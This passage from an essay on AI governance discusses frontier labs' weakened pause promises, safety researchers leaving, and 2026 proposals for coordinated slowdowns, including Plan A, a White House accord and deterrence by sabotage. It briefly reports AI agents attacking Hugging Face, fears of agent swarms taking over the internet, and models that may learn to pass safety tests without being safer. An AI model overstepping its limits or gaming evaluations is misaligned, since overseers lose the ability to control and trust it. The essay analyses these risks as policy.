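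These steps cost money and are evidence that companies will sometimes hold back, but they were brief or partial. *AI #181* observed in August that Astra was still on track for a wide release, and by late October Astra was one point behind Anthropic's best model in Artificial Analysis's ranking. Stopping for a year while rivals carry on would be a much harder choice.

OpenAI's charter promised something close to that. In 2023 the company repeated the promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond* and pointed to a second protection, a cap on shareholders' returns, meant to reduce the temptation to deploy something catastrophic for profit. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. It had already shortened the mission statement in its tax filings. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that the 2024 version no longer mentions safety, and *OpenAI changed its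 mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) also reports the loss of the word "safely". The mission statement's wording is weak evidence of how OpenAI behaves, but removing the cap changes what its shareholders stand to gain.

In April 2026, Altman published new principles that left out the promise to step aside, as Euronews (2026) reported. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. This cooperation could still lead to a joint pause, but the principles don't specify what would trigger it or require OpenAI to give up its own project.

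Altman's reasons had changed too. Euronews quotes him comparing AGI to a "ring of power" that nobody should hold, and he now wants to spread the technology widely. The charter had assumed that one project might be worth helping to win. Its promise to help such a project might soon have mattered, because OpenAI has since predicted that AI could automate all AI research within 18 months, and Anthropic's models are about as capable as its own. If OpenAI considered Anthropic a safety-conscious company that shared its values, it would have had to decide whether the old promise required it to help Anthropic.

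Another weakness is that a founder's intention does not bind a successor or a parent company with shareholders. Hassabis's idea of pausing near the end depended on his being in charge, and he stepped back from day-to-day control of Google DeepMind in August 2026.

A company that sincerely means to stop also needs to know when to stop. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic described scenarios that differ in how hard AI safety turns out to be. In the scenario where safety is close to impossible, it said its job would be to "sound the alarm" and help direct the world's efforts toward preventing dangerous AI. But it warned that the signs of this scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, and that a very dangerous situation might look like a safe one until powerful AI existed. It concluded that it should act as if it might be in that scenario until it had enough evidence to the contrary.

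METR's October review suggests that Anthropic does not have that evidence. Cotra says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests. A promise to stop when the evidence warrants it is therefore hard to break, because the company can nearly always say the evidence is not clear enough.

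### Leaving and staying

Several people who worked at these companies have stopped believing in the plan to win the race safely. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Benton, who had left shortly before, argued that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

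On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, asked others to follow in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with their employers' aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects each company's claim that it must win the race because only it will use the technology morally. He also quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that "the whole race is happening", which is the first premise of the companies' founding argument, and concentrated on making their own work as safe as they could.

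Bengio grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. Some people have recently joined for similar reasons. In September Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the board of its non-profit and the committee that oversees safety. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, says that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it handled the challenge well. He has remained critical since. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his view that laboratories should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence, and the laboratories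 would feel unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

Whether a safety researcher should stay depends partly on who would replace them. If one leaves and the company hires another who is nearly as good, not much changes. But the company may have to slow down if most of them leave at once, or it may carry on with fewer people checking its models. Bengio's argument is stronger if safety work mainly helps the company release products faster. In Gan's model, however, the extra speed cancels only part of the benefit of better safety research, which favours doing the research somewhere.

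People can also do safety research outside the frontier companies. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. He says it is running "the race to avoid catastrophic loss of control". Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, a small sum compared with Anthropic's $500 billion of computing deals. If Anthropic is right that serious safety research needs frontier models, people who leave for LawZero will find their best work harder to do. Benton's choice avoids some of that problem because METR's evaluators now work inside Anthropic without answering to its managers, though they depend on Anthropic for continued access.

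## Agreements to slow development

When one company pauses, its rivals take the lead, which Anthropic has given as a reason for not pausing alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the company's view that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider public deliberation that is missing. If developers slowed down together, they would all gain time without losing their places.

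### Why people thought it was hopeless

Yudkowsky argued in 2006 that political change was far harder than technical work because so many people have to cooperate, and for years most people who feared AI seem to have agreed. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) mocks people who hoped to design a godlike, perfectly good machine before anybody built a bad one, yet thought it delusional to try to talk others out of building the bad one. Grace argues that people should not hold slowing AI to a stricter standard than that plan, but does not claim that slowing AI is easy.

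Grace collects the usual reasons for dismissing the idea of slowing AI development. Scott Alexander suggested that a campaign for caution would mostly slow the United States and the most careful companies, leaving reckless ones to shape the future. Another reason was that coordinating the whole world looked impossible. Steven Byrnes expected regulation to fail because voters and politicians like the jobs and cures that technology brings, and he feared that AI researchers would come to see safety advocates as enemies.

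Grace answers that people hold back valuable technologies all the time. Biologists organised a moratorium on some of the first experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then agreed on rules for the rest. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly any country pursues human cloning or genetic modification of babies, though no treaty requires them all to abstain. China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes.

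Coordination does not always need a treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost nobody gains by eating it. Grace argues that if a superintelligence would probably kill its makers along with everyone else, spreading accurate information about that risk could achieve much of what an agreement would.

To test the claim that everyone has to race, Grace uses a game with two players who each own 10 units. Building AI costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. But if anybody builds, there is some chance z that everyone loses everything. A player who builds alone can expect

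10(1 − z) − 10z − 1 = 9 − 20z,

which is worse than the 0 from mutual restraint once z is above 45%. If the rival builds, a player who holds back loses 10 for certain, while one who builds too loses 1 + 10z on average. Building is then better until z reaches 90%. So both players should race if the risk is below 45%, and neither should build if it is above 90%. In between, each should do whatever the other does. Grace works through the case of 50%, which is a trust dilemma.

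Racing can also be a mistake when the risk is much lower. In one of Grace's examples, an AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts all its effort into speed. Half of one player's safety work also helps the other. A player who puts all its effort into safety cuts its chance of finishing first from 50% to zero, but this is still the best choice in the model because it gets the rival halfway to full safety. Grace calls these models flawed and uses them only to show that the case for racing is not obvious.

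The historical examples are less convincing than the games. Human cloning would not give a country military dominance or a company a trillion-dollar business, and several countries did build nuclear weapons. Grace's list shows that restraint is a normal choice for societies, but the pressure against it is much stronger in AI than in most of these cases.

### What an agreement needs

To slow the race, an agreement would need a measurable limit, a way to check that everyone keeps to it, a penalty for breaking it, and coverage of every developer who could catch up.

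A limit on computing power is the easiest to measure, but it weakens over time. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given capability every year, a fixed cap allows the equivalent of four times as much after two years. A limit on the speed of progress does not have this problem, but speed is hard to measure. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company crosses it when capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to AI research, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimates the speed-up at about double, with a range from 1.3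 to 3 times. An inspector could not tell from those figures whether the company had crossed the threshold.

Developers could also agree to stop when tests find dangerous abilities, an approach explored in *Coordinated Pausing*. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that AGI laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A binding rule would have to define "sufficiently dangerous", which the respondents did not have to agree on.

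The penalty for cheating has to be larger when cheating is hard to detect. A developer that cares only about money gains by cheating if

benefit > chance of detection × penalty.

If a secret training run would bring an advantage worth $20 billion and inspectors have a 25% chance of finding it, the penalty must exceed $80 billion to deter it. If better inspection raised the chance to 80%, the penalty would only need to exceed $25 billion.

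An agreement can delay a given system only until a company outside the agreement builds it. If all the American companies slow down and the Chinese ones do not, each month of delay shortens the American lead by a month, whether the Americans stop completely for a short time or go a little slower for years. Epoch AI puts the average lead at seven months, so an agreement among American companies can gain about seven months before a Chinese company builds the system first. It could gain somewhat more if Chinese companies depend on copying American models, since they would then slow down too.

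Five proposals from 2026 vary in how close they come to meeting these requirements: a letter by employees of AI companies, a detailed scheme called Plan A, a White House accord, a declaration called the Paris Call, and a law that Dario Amodei wants Congress to pass.

| Proposal | Limit | Who checks | Cost of breaking it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | None yet | Nobody yet | None | Nobody yet |
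| Plan A, July | A ceiling on capability that rises over time | American and Chinese auditors | The other country finds out and can race again | The United States and China, then other countries |
| White House accord, September | None on speed | Company teams, outside auditors and boards | Reputation | Six American companies |
| Paris Call, November | None in common | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | Reputation | Six countries and ten companies |
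| Amodei's proposed law, November | A wait before new models help build the next ones | Evaluators inside the companies | Whatever Congress decides | American frontier companies |

### The employees' letter

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026. Reported signatory counts differ because the number kept growing. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 a day later, and Willison gives 1,324. All the signatories worked at frontier AI companies, including some of the most senior employees, such as Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

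In an open letter reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, employees of frontier AI labs ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to slow down. They say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to coordinate a slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, but placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

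Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that pacing was in everyone's interest, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing is easy and commits nobody to anything, but in a trust dilemma each side needs some reason to believe that the other would accept restraint. A public request from senior people at four competing companies provides one. It is also evidence against Byrnes's fear that AI researchers would treat anyone who wanted to slow down as an enemy.

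### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further and said that companies must slow down now. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He changed his mind in the summer of 2026, after AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

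Under his plan, companies first give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and finally governments try to include authoritarian countries. Anthropic took the first step alone. The other two steps need governments, partly because competitors who agree among themselves to hold back a product may break antitrust law.

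Amodei believes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. An agreement among democratic countries probably cannot provide that much time by itself, because the American lead is only about seven months. The countries would have to lengthen the lead or persuade China to slow down as well. Amodei wants to try both by keeping export controls on chips while seeking cooperation on safety. He welcomes the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

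*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on this idea. Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company. The law would also limit how quickly AI could be used to improve AI, and would let the government block risky training. Under the proposed limit, according to Parekh, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

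A waiting period is much easier to measure than a rate of progress, but inspectors would still have to decide which models advance the frontier and which research improves capabilities. They could easily disagree about the research, since Anthropic's category of "alignment capabilities" includes some work that makes products better.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 km/h is closer. In his view, the only safe option is to stop the car.

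The arithmetic supports him on the size of the delay. He assumes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Waits of 14 days would then add up to 84 days, but the company could keep using its previous model during them. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before, each 14-day wait sets research back by less than five days, or about four weeks over six generations. The proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days would set it back by four to six months in total.

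Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a "first small step". Since the rule forbids only research on capabilities, Anthropic could use the new model for safety research during that time. That would give safety research a short head start each time, at the stage when Bostrom expects it to be most productive. It is a sensible rule to include in a law, but far from enough if the safety problem takes years to solve.

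Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks that AI can be built safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He also denies that Anthropic's "race to the top" means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, which was the original Friendly AI plan. But he supports a version of that plan for democracies competing with China.

### The White House accord and the Paris Call

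On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

Under the accord, companies that train frontier models should have four layers of control:

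1. They monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure it does not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

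The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord adds no legal requirements for now, but Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

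The accord therefore provides for extensive audits but does not limit the speed of development. Gan points out that the audits could still lower the risk by making companies take more care. The accord may prove more useful as preparation, because auditors who already know how a company trains its models could enforce a speed limit if Congress later set one. Nvidia's signature could also matter then, because Nvidia can withhold chips that every developer needs, but the accord does not require it to do so.

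Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported. The Call is weaker than the accord as a way to slow development because the two most important governments, the United States and China, and two of the leading developers, Google and Meta, did not sign. Shared warnings could still help, since a government that learns about another country's accident may raise its estimate of how dangerous the technology is.

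### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published a much more ambitious plan in July. Scott Alexander, who wrote part of it, describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) as a story about what would happen if the United States made only good decisions until 2040 while every other country behaved as usual. The plan depends on an agreement with China that neither side could profit from breaking, even if each expected the other to cheat.

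The two governments would start with the chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors could follow every new one from the factory to a licensed customer. Existing chips are harder to trace, but most are in very large data centres, and sales records would help find others. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of them. Both countries would then move their chips to data centres that the other could audit.

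AI companies would keep training and selling models in these data centres, under a ceiling on capability that both governments raised together. In the mid-2030s the governments would pause at about the level of the best human experts and spend roughly ten years using such AIs, under heavy guard, to work on alignment. Around 2040, if they were very confident that the AIs were aligned, they would give the AIs the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons. People would continue to run ordinary policy. The result would resemble the sovereign AI of the early Friendly AI plan, but two governments and many rival companies, rather than one small team, would have checked it for years.

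China might agree to slow development because it shares the fear of losing control of AI and because it is behind, so an agreement that kept the two countries level would improve its position. This is plausible, but the United States would have a reason to refuse, since it would be giving up its lead. Plan A deals with this by assuming a wise American president. The role-playing games with a willing and an unwilling American government suggest that much depends on that assumption.

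The hidden 1.5% of chips also limits how long an agreement can work. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using them would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Such a project would have about one sixty-seventh of the country's computing power. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, then after about six years the project could do what had at first required every chip in the country. The ten-year estimate therefore depends heavily on how fast methods improve and whether they leak. Eventually, a dangerous AI might need no more hardware than a university has, and inspectors could not then find every project.

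Agreements also break down for political reasons. Alexander notes that the main nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undermined them, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. This is why Plan A aims to finish within a decade or two instead of stopping AI indefinitely.

Plan A comes closest to meeting all four requirements, but it may take too long to set up. The equipment for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to develop. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation of METR's figures puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. If that is even roughly right, the two countries would need a cruder rule first, such as Amodei's waiting periods or a temporary halt to the largest training runs.

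### Deterrence instead of trust

If governments cannot agree, they might still restrain each other by threatening sabotage, as Hendrycks proposes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, calls the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government could begin by spying on a rival and secretly corrupting a training run, then attack the computers or power supply of a data centre, and finally bomb it.

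The threat penalizes racing without requiring anyone's consent, but a government still has to know when to carry it out. Suppose 2% of large AI projects are secret bids for dominance, and spies flag 90% of those bids and 5% of the other projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 18 real bids and 49 innocent projects, so only 27% of their alarms would be right.

A strike could also start a war. If a government values losing to a dominant rival at −100 and the expected harm from a strike, including the danger of escalation, at −30, it should strike only if it is more than 30% sure that it would otherwise lose. This evidence does not meet that threshold, and a rival who knows this has little reason to fear a strike. If inspections cut the false alarms from 5% to 1%, an alarm would be right 65% of the time, and the threat would become believable. Deterrence works better with the inspections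 that an agreement would provide, so it cannot fully replace an agreement.

Even a country with perfect spies might not know when to sabotage a rival's project. Anthropic's research has been speeding up gradually, and no single day separates ordinary commercial work from a bid for superintelligence. A country that strikes early attacks a company selling software, and one that waits may find that the leader's AI can already defend the project. Sabotage also does nothing about competition between companies in the same country. Relying on the threat of sabotage as the main plan would be reckless, although governments may make that threat whether or not anybody recommends it.

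### Objections to slowing down

Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". He meant that a company was asking for rules that would protect it from competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself.

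The suspicion is reasonable, because rich companies can afford audits and risk reports more easily than small ones. A waiting period is different because it applies only to companies with frontier models, and the leaders are so close together that a rule binding only the front-runner could make it lose the lead. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the November plan, so investors do not seem to have expected serious harm, though one morning's price is weak evidence for a stock this volatile. Karpf's objection applies better to the White House accord than to a law with outside evaluators. The best protection against capture is for Congress to write the rules and for somebody other than the companies to appoint and pay the evaluators.

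A slowdown can also help the least careful developer, as Alexander feared. This is a decisive objection to slowing down alone for long, but it counts against an agreement only if reckless developers stay outside it. Open-weight models are the hardest to include, because nobody can recall them once they are public. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* points out that the employees' letter came days after the same companies had championed openness. Open models trail the best closed models by only about four months, so an agreement among the makers of closed models would gain little more time than that unless it also covered open models or the chips needed to train them.

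Some people also argue that a pause leads to a faster and more dangerous jump when it ends. Chips and methods keep improving while nobody uses them to train stronger models, so developers can leap forward all at once. Gan's model gives an idea of the size of this effect. Research speed in the model grows with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year, and the dangerous period before AI surpasses every human scientist takes 18 months at full speed. The formula for the length of that period, T, after a pause of P months at the start is

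2^(T/12) − 1 = (2^(18/12) − 1)/2^(P/12).

| Pause at the start | Time needed afterwards | Delay to the finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None |
| 1 year | 11 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |

Faster progress after a two-year pause would cancel about half of the delay. Developers would pass through the dangerous period almost three times as fast, with less time to notice a problem at one level of capability before reaching the next. But safety researchers would have two more years before that period began, which on Gan's assumptions would cut the danger at every later stage by 87%. The model also assumes that a given gain in capability is equally risky whether it takes a day or a month, which people who fear a sudden jump deny.

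An agreement can reduce the jump by limiting the supply of chips as well as their use, or by raising the ceiling gradually instead of removing it all at once. Plan A would do both. A pause only on large training runs would do neither, and would be most likely to end badly if it collapsed suddenly while both sides had data centres full of chips and each government expected the other to resume training first.
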